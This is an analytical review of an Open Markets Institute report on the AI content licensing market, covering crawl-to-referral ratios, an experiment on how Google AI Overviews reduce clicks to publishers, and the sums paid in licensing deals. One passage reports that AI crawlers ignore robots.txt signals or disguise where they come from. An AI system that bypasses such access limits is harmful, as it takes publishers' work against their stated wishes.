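# The Open Markets Institute's report on the AI content licensing market

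## The report, its authors and its main claims

*Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths: Mapping the AI Content Licensing Market* is a study of how AI companies obtain, value and pay for the news and creative work their systems use. Courtney Radsch and Karina Montoya wrote it for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington, DC. The institute's *Reports & White Papers* page dates it to 27 April 2026, and most discussion of it followed in May and early June. Radsch and Montoya argue that the market has structural flaws that will not correct themselves. They also argue that AI companies are destroying the economic base of the content they depend on, because AI products keep readers away from the sites that produce it and little of the lost income comes back as licence fees.

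### The authors and their method

Radsch is a journalist and scholar who spent years at the Committee to Protect Journalists. She came to copyright late, from digital rights activism, where people mostly saw it as an obstacle. She directs the institute's media centre, and Montoya, also a journalist, is its programme manager. The centre began in 2019 as the Center for Journalism and Liberty and still had that name when the report came out. Later in 2026 the institute renamed it the Center for Media and Digital Governance, as announced in *The Center for Journalism & Liberty Is Now The Center for Media*, so the report circulates under both names. Montoya (2026), in *News orgs steer AI development away from Big Tech's capture*, links to a copy with the new initials, CMDG, in its file name.

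In testimony to an Oregon legislative committee, Radsch (2024) described the institute as a political economy think tank that promotes competition policy and takes no corporate or government money. In 2026 it did thank the Proton Foundation for including it among ten groups that shared a fundraiser worth more than $1 million. The foundation is the non-profit behind Proton Mail, an email service that competes with Google's Gmail. The centre is also close to publishers. It has run a strategy group with them for some time, and it presented its work on the licensing market in an Open Markets Institute *Webinar* held jointly with the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association. This background does not make the findings wrong, but it helps explain why Radsch and Montoya first ask who controls how sellers reach buyers, whereas an economist might have started with how much a language model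 gains from one more news article.

The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), from a call on 5 May, describes most fully how the work came about. Radsch said the research began about two years earlier, when the centre first met TollBit and ProRata, two startups that wanted to connect publishers with AI companies. The centre then gathered journalism support groups and publishers from several countries every couple of months, and brought in the startups' founders to explain what they were offering. The institute's press release, *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, reports more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, content creators and licensing startups.

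Interviews like these are a good way to learn what the startups sell, how they charge, and what publishers want to know but cannot find out. Because most contracts are confidential, there is almost no other way to learn this. But interviews cannot show how common a practice is, since the people who agree to talk are not a representative sample, or what a publisher would have earned if AI answers had never appeared. The institute's list of interviewees also does not mention the large AI developers, which are on the buyers' side of the market. And a startup that sells publishers information about crawlers has a reason to stress how little publishers know.

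Most of the report's numbers come from other sources. In *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, a summary for the publishers' association Digital Content Next, Price (2026) names TollBit, one of the marketplaces the report studies, as the source of the data on how often users follow links. Radsch says the estimate of lost advertising income comes from the industry.

In an article for the think tank Brookings, *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), she writes that a UK House of Lords committee and a study for the European Parliament reached the same diagnosis by different methods. By her account, the committee found that rights holders often cannot discover whether anyone has used their work, and the study found that voluntary licensing produces selective deals and patchy coverage. These findings support her on those two points, but they bear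 less on Radsch and Montoya's claims about the startups, which are the newer part of their work.

The institute calls the report the first comprehensive analysis of its kind, a claim to treat with some caution. A year earlier, the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Journalism Zero* (2025) had already used interviews to study how publishers and technology companies were dealing with generative AI. In March 2026, CEPIC's *Content Superpower* (2026) also claimed to be the first comprehensive account, in its case of how UK publishers of books and journals license content for AI. It described an established and thriving market, a more optimistic picture than the institute's, but the two reports concern different sellers. Book and journal publishers had been licensing their works for automated analysis for a decade, and they do not depend on search traffic as many news sites do. On the call, Radsch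 made the narrower claim that the report was the first comprehensive "political economy analysis" of the AI content market, which is easier to accept.

### How an AI company obtains and uses an article

Radsch gives the example of a small-town reporter who finishes a story about the local school board in the evening. By morning, an AI system may have copied the story, used its facts to write an answer, and shown that answer to someone who never visits the newspaper's site. Publishers and AI companies argue about each of these steps.

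A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages, copies their content and follows their links to more pages. Search engines have worked this way since the 1990s, and publishers put up with it because of an unwritten bargain. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, describe this bargain as content in exchange for acknowledgement and traffic. An AI company can use the copied pages in two quite different ways.

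One is training, which happens before a model is released. The developer assembles an enormous body of text and has the model repeatedly predict what comes next in it. Each time, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. By the end, the parameters reflect grammar, style and many facts. The school board story has changed them very slightly, but it is not stored in them as a document anyone could look up, though models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Nobody can tell from an ordinary answer which articles shaped it. Training also stops at some date. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, its training did not cover events after 2021.

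Retrieval fills that gap. When a user asks what the school board decided, the system turns the question into a search, finds the story in an index or fetches it from the newspaper's site, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The model then writes its answer from them, with or without a link to the source. Engineers call this grounding or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Retrieval is easier to charge for than training because it happens again with each new question, and the company can log which pages it fetched. Training on an article is over before the product goes on sale, and the article's contribution is very hard to trace. Price notes that many negotiations therefore cover continuing access and leave past training aside.

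Publishers who object to any of this can use robots.txt, a text file on their website that names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should stay out of. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the pages. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, write that technology firms sometimes ignore such signals, get around limits on how fast they may fetch pages, or hide where their crawlers come from. The Open Markets Institute put the rate at which AI bots bypass voluntary restrictions at 12.9 percent, up from 3.3 percent six months before. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that technology companies consider AI agents, programs that browse the web on a user's instructions, exempt from robots.txt on the grounds that they act for the user.

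A content licence is a rights holder's legal permission to use a work in specified ways and on specified terms, usually for money, whereas robots.txt is a request about access. A licence for AI may cover training, retrieval or both. It may set a lump sum or a price per use, and it may require the AI company to name and link to the source. CJR's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* describes a standard called Really Simple Licensing, which lets publishers post such terms in machine-readable form. An AI company needs a licence only for uses that the law reserves to the rights holder, and dozens of lawsuits are about whether training is one of them.

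### Three tiers of payment

Radsch and Montoya divide the market into three tiers, according to how AI companies pay publishers and creators, if they pay them at all.

The most visible tier is direct deals, which are contracts with confidential terms between one AI company and one publisher. The publishers are mostly national or global brands, which Radsch says are also the most capable of suing. According to Price's summary, OpenAI has signed about 35 publishers, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has around 20 outlets in its programme. Radsch objects to this tier partly because every publisher would have to reach terms with every company that wants data, and she says even OpenAI has only a couple of people in its partnerships department doing such deals.

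Marketplaces are meant to solve that problem by acting as intermediaries through which many publishers offer content to many AI buyers. Since 2024, the field has grown from a handful of Silicon Valley startups to more than a dozen companies. Radsch names TollBit, Sphere AI, ScalePost, Created by Humans, ProRata and Miso.ai among the startups. Microsoft and Cloudflare, which are much larger, have joined them. Cloudflare's network carries about a fifth of the world's internet traffic. The marketplaces' services include detecting and blocking crawlers, charging for access, and estimating how much each source contributed to an answer. They often hope to sell to smaller AI firms, which have no staff to negotiate with hundreds of publishers and cannot afford to cover their customers' legal risk as Microsoft and Google can. Some of these buyers want material that few people would think of as journalism.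 One startup, for example, told the researchers about a client who was looking for magazine layouts.

The unpaid majority consists of local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English, specialised outlets, and individual journalists and creators. Radsch thinks losing these producers would do the most civic harm.

The line between the marketplaces and the unpaid majority is less clear than the three-tier map suggests, because the map tends to conflate joining a marketplace with earning money from it. In her Brookings article, Radsch calls small publishers "effectively absent" from the market. On the Capitol Forum call, however, she counted thousands of publishers on the marketplaces, including a Danish collective that represents 99 percent of the country's publishers and had just signed with ProRata. The institute's press release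 defines the unpaid majority as outside "any licensing or compensation framework". By that definition, a Danish local paper in the collective is no longer part of the unpaid majority, whether or not it has received any money.

### The structural flaws

The institute warned in its press release that the market is "doomed to fail unless it fixes three major structural flaws". Neither the release nor the institute's *The Corner Newsletter* lists the three flaws. The newsletter mentions only "existing structural flaws" that the new market is replicating, and a heading in Radsch's Brookings article refers to three tiers and one structural problem. Four complaints recur in her article and her interview, but matching them to the three flaws would be guesswork.

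The startups have built a business on the complaint that publishers lack information. An AI company knows which pages it fetched, how often it used them and what it earned from the product. The publisher usually knows none of this, and because contracts are secret, it does not know what other publishers got either. Radsch says that publishers are "negotiating blind". A publisher that cannot tell whether its archive is used in ten answers a day or ten million has no basis for naming a price.

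Her complaint about control is that the companies whose AI products draw readers away from publishers are also building the marketplaces where publishers must go to replace the lost income. She calls this the double bind. She thinks it can arise without bad intent, or even the exclusive contracts that competition authorities know how to challenge. A large company's technical standard becomes the one everybody uses, the company has better data than anyone else, and the startups that might have competed with it depend on venture capital and may end up selling themselves to it.

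Radsch argues that most publishers are left out of licensing deals because of how bargaining power is distributed. AI companies pay publishers that can sue or whose brand they want, and neither trait is a measure of how much a community would miss an outlet. She adds that this also hurts the AI companies, since a model that draws on licensed material from a few large publishers gives a skewed picture of the world.

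Of Radsch's complaints, the one about value goes back furthest in her own work, to an earlier brief on what journalism is worth to AI. She argues that most negotiations start from the visits a publisher has lost, because search engines and social networks taught publishers to measure their value by traffic. But the school board story does more for an AI company than replace a lost visit. It helps train the model in language and reasoning, supplies a checkable fact and keeps the answer up to date, and the newspaper's name gives the answer some credibility. For the same reason, she rejects the practice of pricing retrieval separately from training. A retrieval system could fetch the story without a trained model, but it could not write the answer, so a fee for retrieval alone treats everything the model learned earlier as free.

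### The argument as a chain of claims

Put in order, the case that Radsch and Montoya make runs roughly as follows.

1. The open web paid for journalism through an exchange. Publishers let search engines copy their pages, and search engines sent back readers, from whom publishers earned advertising and subscription income.
2. AI companies copy the same pages and send back very few readers, so publishers lose income while the copying goes on.
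3. AI systems need a continuing supply of reliable, current, human-made content, for training and for retrieval.
4. Licence fees could in principle replace the lost income, but direct deals reach few publishers and do not protect even those few from the loss of traffic.
5. Marketplaces could reach the rest, but large technology companies are coming to control them.
6. Producers without income produce less, or close their sites to crawlers, and the quality of AI answers falls. Radsch and Montoya call this content cannibalization.
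7. The market will not repair itself, and the prices, commissions and rules that companies settle on now will be hard to change later.
8. Legislators should therefore act soon, through statutory licences, collective bargaining, compulsory disclosure, systems that trace and pay for the sources of answers, and guaranteed inclusion of local and independent media.

Someone who rejected the claims about AI's dependence on fresh content could still accept much of the rest as a complaint that companies are unfairly profiting from work they have not paid for. The dependence makes this a problem for AI companies and their users as well. Radsch's advice to publishers, that they have more bargaining power than they tend to use, is also based on it. CJR quotes the report's statement that journalism deserves recognition "not as a favor or as a product of platform goodwill".

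That dependence is in tension with the claim that the market will not repair itself. If AI companies need journalism to survive, they would seem to have every reason to pay for it without legislators forcing them to. Radsch replies that they do have this interest, but that nothing in the current market makes them act on it. Economists would call this a free-rider problem. If one AI company keeps a newspaper in business, all its competitors can crawl it too, so each company does best if somebody else pays. The strength of Radsch's reply depends on whether publishers can keep out the companies that do not pay, and on how much worse AI systems would get if publishers stopped producing content.

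## How AI answers reduce traffic to publishers

Radsch and Montoya start by arguing that AI companies send little traffic back to publishers. They cite figures for how heavily AI companies crawl, how few visitors they send and how much money publishers lose. Several of these figures are out of date or measure something else. There is now good experimental evidence that AI answers reduce visits to publishers, but it is largely separate from those figures.

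### The exchange behind the open web

Suppose the small-town newspaper had published its school board story in 2010. Google crawled the page and added it to its index. When someone searched for the school's name, Google showed a headline, a link and a line or two of text. That wasn't enough to learn what the board had decided, so the person clicked. On the newspaper's site, the visitor saw advertisements, which earned the newspaper money, and perhaps an offer to subscribe. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, adds in *Content Independence Day* (2025) that some people publish just for the pleasure of being read. Google also profited from the visit, since it had bought the advertising company DoubleClick and built AdSense to place ads on other people's sites. Radsch writes in her Brookings article that within a decade search had become the dominant driver of publishers' revenue.

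An AI answer interrupts this sequence between the link and the click. Since May 2024, Google has shown many American users AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model and usually placed above the search results. Google still crawls the story and shows a link to it, but the person has already read that the board voted to close the school. A chatbot may not show a list of results. If the person doesn't click, the newspaper can't show them an advertisement or offer them a subscription. Google had been moving in this direction for years. Prince cites research in which 75 percent of mobile searches ended without the user leaving Google, because of an earlier feature, the answer box.

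It is hard to work out from first principles how many visits publishers lose to AI overviews. The overviews link to their sources, which could bring some sites new readers, and people who find searching easier may search more. In an article for the Reuters Institute, Marina Adami cites a survey in which a third of users said they consistently click the source links in AI search answers, while 28 percent said they rarely or never do.

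### Crawl-to-referral ratios

The most quoted numbers compare how many pages a company's crawlers fetch with how many visitors it sends back. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that Google started at two crawls per visitor and is now at 13 to 16. Radsch put Perplexity at 369 and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, as high as 73,000. According to Price, the report's figure for OpenAI is about 1,700.

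Most of these ratios come from Cloudflare, which began publishing them in July 2025. Belson and Rhea explain the method in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*. Cloudflare counts the web pages that a company's crawlers request from sites on Cloudflare's network. It then divides that count by the number of page requests in which the browser's Referer header lists one of the company's own sites as the source of the visit.

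The 2-to-1 figure for Google first circulated widely after Prince gave it in a CNBC interview on 21 May 2025. According to an explainer by the trade site PPC Land, he said Google had fetched two pages per visitor a decade earlier, six by late 2024 and fifteen by that spring. That would put the 2-to-1 rate at about 2015, whereas Radsch places it at the turn of the century. Her range of 13 to 16 fits Cloudflare's values of 16.7 for May 2025 and 13.1 for June. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from a July 2025 Cloudflare post with data from June, according to *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a set of notes on that post. Perplexity's 369 is higher than any monthly value Cloudflare gave for the first seven months of 2025, so it probably comes from another period or another company's measurements. If another company measured it, it should not be in the same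 list, because different methods give different ratios.

The figures for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were about ten months old when the report came out, and some have since changed a great deal. The 2025 values in the table come from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025). The latest values come from AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026) for OpenAI and Anthropic, PPC Land for Google, and another Cloudflare post of August 2025 for Perplexity.

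| Company | Cited by Radsch and Montoya | January 2025 | July 2025 | Latest figure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13–16 | 3.8 | 5.4 | about 5 (2026) |
| Perplexity | 369 | 54.6 | 194.8 | 118 (August 2025) |
| OpenAI | about 1,700 | 1,217 | 1,091 | 800–1,800 (range to June 2026) |
| Anthropic | about 73,000 | 286,930 | 38,066 | below 2,000 (June 2026) |

Even these numbers should be read with caution. *Everyone Is Quoting the Same Number and Getting Different Answers* (Forrester, 2026) lists seven ratios for Anthropic, from 70,900 down to 2,237, all attributed to Cloudflare and published within about thirteen months. Two ratios for the same month differ by a factor of about seventeen. Old figures have also been presented as new. PPC Land reports that a dashboard Cloudflare opened in July 2026 showed ratios from 118 to nearly 50,000, exactly the values Cloudflare gave for Perplexity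 and Anthropic in the first week of August 2025.

Anthropic's ratio was so high mainly because its crawlers were collecting text for training. In the year to July 2025, training accounted for 80 percent of the AI crawling Cloudflare saw, search for 18 percent and requests on behalf of users for 2 percent. Training crawlers don't send users to publishers' sites, but Cloudflare counts their requests together with those of the same company's search crawlers. Anthropic gave Claude web search with clickable sources in March 2025, at first only for paying users in the United States, and Cloudflare links the later fall in the ratio to this. A ratio of 73,000 is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic took a great deal of text and sent publishers few visitors, but poor evidence that newspapers lost readers to Claude.

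The ratios also exclude some visits. Claude's app sends no Referer header when a user follows a link, and Belson and Rhea believe the same is true of other companies' apps, so they warn that the published ratios may be too high by an unknown amount.

A ratio of crawls to visits does not measure lost visits. If Google's crawler began to fetch every page twice as often, Google's ratio would double, but newspapers would have as many readers as before. Prince overlooks this when he writes that traffic is 750 times harder to get from OpenAI than it originally was from Google, and 30,000 times harder from Anthropic. He seems to have divided each company's ratio by Google's original ratio of two crawls per visit. But much of the crawling he counts was never meant to bring visitors, and publishers had no earlier traffic from Anthropic to lose.

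Cloudflare has an obvious interest in these numbers, so its counts deserve more trust than the conclusions it draws from them. It launched the ratio on 1 July 2025, the same day it announced that it would block AI crawlers by default for new customers and offer publishers a way to charge them. But it also published its formula, its warning about apps and the steep fall in Anthropic's ratio, which don't help it sell its services.

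### An experiment with AI Overviews

Measuring how many visits publishers lose to AI answers requires knowing what the same people would have done without those answers. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this directly in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show that they did more on their computers than fill in surveys.

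The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks. It changed nothing for 396 people. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. The deletion was hard to spot. More than 95 percent of people in each of the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or were not sure.

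Agarwal and Sen revised their results in June, and PPC Land summarises the new version. On searches that triggered an Overview, people for whom the extension hid it made 0.62 clicks per search to outside websites, and people who saw it made 0.37, a reported fall of 39.8 percent. The share of searches that ended without a visit to an outside site rose from 54 to 73 percent. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as one would expect if the Overviews caused the difference.

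Earlier estimates were in the same range but rested on weaker evidence. Ahrefs, a search marketing company, put the loss of clicks for top-ranking pages at 34.5 percent in April 2025 and at 58 percent in February 2026. Studies of this kind compare periods before and after Google introduced Overviews, or searches with and without them. Without random assignment, these comparisons can overstate the effect, because the searches that trigger an Overview tend to be ones a short summary can answer, and people may click less on those anyway.

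The loss came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 87 percent of them. Hiding an Overview that appeared lower down made no measurable difference. Google chose the positions, not the experimenters, so differences between the searches may explain part of this. Links inside the Overviews did little to make up for the loss. They received about 8 percent of all clicks, according to an article by Agarwal and Sen in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

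The 40 percent figure applies only to searches with an Overview, which were about 41 percent of searches in the experiment. Across all searches, the April draft gives an average of 0.52 outside clicks per search with Overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of about 19 percent. Some of that fall may be chance, since part of the gap came from searches that had no Overview to hide. The overall loss will grow if Google shows Overviews more often. It may also grow if people move to AI Mode, where participants made 0.36 outside clicks per search, against 0.53 for those who used Google as usual. Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode result as exploratory because many people assigned to it dropped out or found ways around it.

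The experiment was limited to desktop computers in one country over two weeks. It counted visits to every kind of outside website, and newspapers may lose more or less traffic than recipe sites or online shops.

### Google's reply

Google published its main public defence, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, before the experiment. It states that total clicks from search to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which the user does not quickly return, and that Overviews lead people to search more. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site, pointed out that Google had published no data supporting these claims. Google also dismissed a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on results about half as often when a summary appeared. According to PPC Land, Google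 called the study's searches unrepresentative.

The experiment is also relevant to Google's other two claims. Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how often people used the back button, how often they left a site within ten seconds or how long they stayed. If Overviews mostly removed worthless clicks, the extra visits people made without them should have been shorter. Participants were also just as satisfied with Google without Overviews.

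The evidence that Overviews have no effect on how often people search is weaker than Agarwal and Sen's summary suggests. In the April draft, people with Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and people without them made about five fewer, but the margin of error is so wide that Overviews could be raising the number of searches by a fifth. Their count of total clicks is a better answer to Google because it includes clicks from any extra searches. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made about 16 outside clicks over the two weeks, and people whose extension hid it made 7 to 8 more.

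Google could be right that its total traffic to websites has held steady. Total clicks can stay level while each search produces fewer if people search more every year, for reasons that may have little to do with Overviews. News sites could also be losing traffic while the total for the whole web stays stable. Cloudflare reported that Google's referrals to its news customers were 9 percent lower in March 2025 than in January, and 15 percent lower in April. But a few months of data are not enough to separate the effect of AI from ordinary swings in demand for news, and the same data show a spike around the American election of November 2024. Google has the figures that could settle this, and in June 2026 the UK's competition regulator ordered it to share data on AI clicks with publishers. Montoya writes that Google had long refused to do so.

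### The 0.04 percent and the $2 billion

Radsch says that AI systems supply 0.04 percent of publishers' external referrals, against 85 percent for Google. She did not give a source on the call, but her figures closely resemble TollBit's. Digiday reports a later TollBit estimate of 0.12 percent for AI tools and roughly 80 percent for Google, or 678 visitors from Google for each one from an AI application. If both estimates are TollBit's, the AI share has tripled. Digiday also cites the marketing company Conductor, which puts AI referrals at 1 percent of all website traffic across ten industries. This does not contradict TollBit's estimate, because it covers different sites and a different total. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) confirms that, as of November, AI referrals had grown but remained a small share of traffic.

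TollBit also has an interest here, because it sells publishers ways to charge AI companies, and a publisher that gets almost no visitors from chatbots has more reason to sign up. But nobody seriously disputes that the share is tiny.

The share shows how little traffic chatbots send to publishers, which is relevant to the claim that the old exchange has ended, but it does not show how much traffic AI has taken away. It also appears to leave out AI Overviews, the AI product that most affects publishers. A click on a link inside an AI Overview comes from a Google page, so a count based on the Referer header attributes it to Google. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that Google sends publishers about 88 percent of their referrals. A modest fall in clicks from Google therefore removes far more visitors than chatbots could replace at their present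 size.

The estimate of lost income is less well supported. When The Capitol Forum's Teddy Downey raised the figure of $2 billion a year, Radsch replied that these were "industry estimates" that compared lost referrals with digital advertising. She did not name the estimator, the countries covered or the method. The simplest estimate would multiply lost visits by the average advertising income per visit. A loss of $2 billion would mean 100 billion fewer visits a year at two cents a visit, or 40 billion at five cents. The estimator would also have to guess how many visits publishers would have had without AI, and an estimate based only on advertising leaves out subscriptions. The true loss could be well above or well below $2 billion.

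Estimates of the loss also depend heavily on whether the estimator attributes the whole decline in traffic to AI. Weiss and colleagues, who write for Cloudflare, report that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40 percent in less than a year in some heavily crawled categories, but they do not separate the causes. Traffic also shifts when Google changes its ranking of results and when interest in news rises or falls. Some publishers may have increased their losses by blocking AI crawlers. PPC Land's explainer describes research from Rutgers and Wharton, revised in April 2026, in which publishers that did so lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The researchers attribute this mainly to those publishers' names appearing less often in AI answers. An earlier version of the study put the loss for large publishers at 23 percent of monthly visits, so the size of this effect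 is uncertain.

Chatbots take visitors from some sites directly. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the programming forum Stack Overflow and the homework-help company Chegg were visibly hurt in 2023, before Google launched AI Overviews. Both offered the kind of answers a chatbot can give on its own. The effect on news sites is less direct. Adami writes that only a small minority of people ask chatbots about news, but that people now ask them many other questions, about travel for example, that might once have led them through Google to a news publisher's site.

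### From lost clicks to lost income and jobs

The Open Markets Institute's press release for the report goes further, linking the loss of traffic to billions in lost revenue and continuing layoffs of journalists. Researchers have rigorously measured only the first step in this argument, that an AI Overview sharply reduces the chance that a person on a desktop computer visits an outside website.

Agarwal and Sen did not measure publishers' income, but their results suggest that the lost visits were worth about as much as the ones that remain, since people stayed just as long on the sites they reached. If its readers behave like the participants in the experiment, a newspaper that gets half its visits from Google search would lose 19 percent of those visits, or a little under a tenth of its total. Its advertising income might fall by roughly the same proportion. The effect on subscriptions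 is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the lost visitors would eventually have paid. A loss of that size would hurt a newspaper with thin margins, but it is much smaller than the "collapse" in traffic the institute describes. Losses could approach that scale if Overviews spread much further or AI Mode replaces ordinary search.

Publishers that earn less will probably employ fewer journalists, but this is an inference, and the press release contains no estimate of how many layoffs AI has caused. Newsrooms also had other reasons to cut staff. Montoya writes that Big Tech's control of digital markets had already "gutted" the business model of news. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing newsrooms that rely heavily on search with similar ones that do not, using accounts and staff numbers from before and after Google introduced Overviews.

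## Direct deals: which publishers are paid and which are not

Licence fees could replace some of the income that publishers lose when fewer readers click through to their sites. Most payments of known size come from direct deals. Radsch and Montoya object that these deals reach very few publishers and do not protect even those few from losing visits. Plenty of evidence shows that few publishers have deals, but the claim about visits is harder to assess because it depends on one set of TollBit figures that can be read in two ways.

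### What an AI company buys

Tobitt (2026), who keeps the list *Who's suing AI and who's signing* for the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that in the usual deal the AI company can use the publisher's articles to answer users' questions, and the publisher can use the AI company's technology to build its own products. If part of the payment comes as credits for that technology, the publisher gets less cash than the headline sum suggests.

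Contracts differ a lot. The New York Times's deal with Amazon covers the newspaper, its cooking site and its sports site, The Athletic. According to Everything-PR's *The publishers who took the deal*, Amazon may use them in its voice assistant Alexa, its shopping assistant Rufus and its underlying models. Reuters's deals cover its text archive but exclude live news, pictures, video and audio, according to a talk by Thomson Reuters chief executive Steve Hasker, relayed in Playwire's *Reuters' AI Licensing Strategy*. Hasker keeps the contracts short so that AI companies soon have to negotiate again. Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, based on usage. Google's first AI deals with publishers, from December 2025, do not mention licensing. They build on existing partnerships, mainly under News Showcase, a Google scheme for paying publishers.

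Whether a deal is a "licence" can be disputed. Regan Smith is general counsel of the News/Media Alliance, the publishers' association that works with the Open Markets Institute. In *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, Smith (2025) writes that some AI developers hedge on the legal question by claiming to license only "access to" works. The law professor Matthew Sag disagrees with her about what licensing can achieve, but in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) also points out that several famous deals mainly buy reliable delivery of content for retrieval. Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, but Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and could not have sued Google for infringing it.

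Publishers with deals may also get more visibility. *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) describes large feature boxes in which ChatGPT shows licensed publishers' work when it is relevant to the question.

Content that a publisher leaves out of its AI licences can still appear in AI answers. Reuters excludes its live news from its licences, but Hasker said a chatbot returned more or less the whole Reuters article when he asked about a Russian missile strike on Ukraine, and again when he later asked about the conflict between India and Pakistan. He did not name the company behind the chatbot.

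### Why the terms stay secret

Both sides have reasons to keep the price secret. An AI company that pays one newspaper $20 million does not want the next newspaper to start negotiating from that figure. The newspaper may be about to negotiate with another AI company, and would rather not reveal how little it accepted or which rights it gave up. Sometimes they conceal the deal itself. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports a multi-year agreement that the magazine publisher's former chief executive, Roger Lynch, disclosed. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026), a media newsletter, links to a report that the Belgian newspaper group Mediahuis secretly agreed a €40 million deal with Google.

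Secrecy hurts publishers more than AI companies. OpenAI has signed about 35 publishers by Radsch and Montoya's count, so it knows what each of them was willing to accept. Each publisher knows only its own price and otherwise depends on leaks, which mostly concern the largest deals. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's contract with OpenAI good business for News Corp but an exception that other publishers mistake for a baseline. A small publisher that makes this mistake may ask for more than anyone will pay, or budget for an offer that never comes.

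### The sums

Price's summary makes clear that Radsch and Montoya's figures come from different kinds of sources. The table adds three deals. Tobitt lists News Corp's contract with Meta, and White mentions Mediahuis's deal with Google. The source for the Times's earlier deal with Google is Rob Kelly, a podcast host who keeps a spreadsheet of AI licensing deals. He explains his findings in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

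| Publisher and buyer | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | $250 million over five years | Press reports, estimated value |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Reported maximum |
| The New York Times and Google | $100 million | Kelly's list, length of contract not stated |
| The New York Times and Amazon | About $20 million a year | Press reports, some as high as $25 million |
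| People Inc. and OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | A minimum, original source not stated |
| Thomson Reuters, all AI licences | $33 million | Revenue the company itself reported |
| Mediahuis and Google | €40 million | Press report of a secret deal |

These sums are hard to compare. Thomson Reuters has already earned its $33 million, which comes from several contracts. News Corp's $250 million is an estimate of one contract's total value, and the sum for its Meta deal is an upper limit.

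Kelly thinks the fees are worth more than they seem. He used to run content licensing at the magazine publisher CMP Media, where he sold a feed of a million articles to companies such as LexisNexis and Bloomberg. He remembers the business as close to pure profit. The publisher has already paid for the articles, so selling them to another buyer costs almost nothing. News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI is modest next to a media company's revenue, but Kelly argues it could exceed the profit of most News Corp publications.

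The fees are small, however, compared with the cost of reporting. PPC Land's *New York Times journalism costs 2bn a year* (2026) quotes the Times's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, as saying the company spent close to $2 billion in a year to produce about half a million works of journalism, or roughly $4,000 per work. Amazon's $20 million covers about 1 percent of that, or $40 per work. The Times also sells the same journalism to readers, advertisers and other AI companies, so Amazon does not have to cover the whole cost. But licence fees of this size can only supplement a newsroom's other income.

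Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* describes licensing as a noticeable source of income for publishers in early 2026, when automated advertising sales were weak. OpenAI had paid People Inc., which owns People and InStyle, but the company's chief executive, Neil Vogel, reported that Google search traffic was falling and said he expected it to keep falling.

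Most publishers would earn far less. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a guide from Prebid, which develops software for selling online advertising. Direct deals pay up to $50 million a year and let the publisher keep the whole fee, but most go to the largest groups. At the guide's lowest rate of $0.001 a page, AI companies would have to fetch 16 billion pages to match the minimum OpenAI pays People Inc. The small-town newspaper would need 50 million fetches to pay one reporter $50,000.

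### From training to retrieval, and signs of a slowdown

Kelly had logged 99 deals by September 2026. In June, Logue (2026), in *AI Licensing Deal Tracker*, counted more than 90 publicly disclosed deals for the research firm Outsell, which follows professional information as well as news. Smith wrote of "hundreds" a year earlier. The counts differ partly because people define a deal differently. For example, one article Smith cites is about agreements in which a publisher, News Corp's Dow Jones, was the buyer and more than 4,000 news outlets were the sellers.

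Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, and that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the shift may be smaller than it looks. But crawlers' behaviour has changed in the same direction. Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping* reports TollBit data showing that training crawls fell by around 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while fetches for retrieval rose by around 33 percent.

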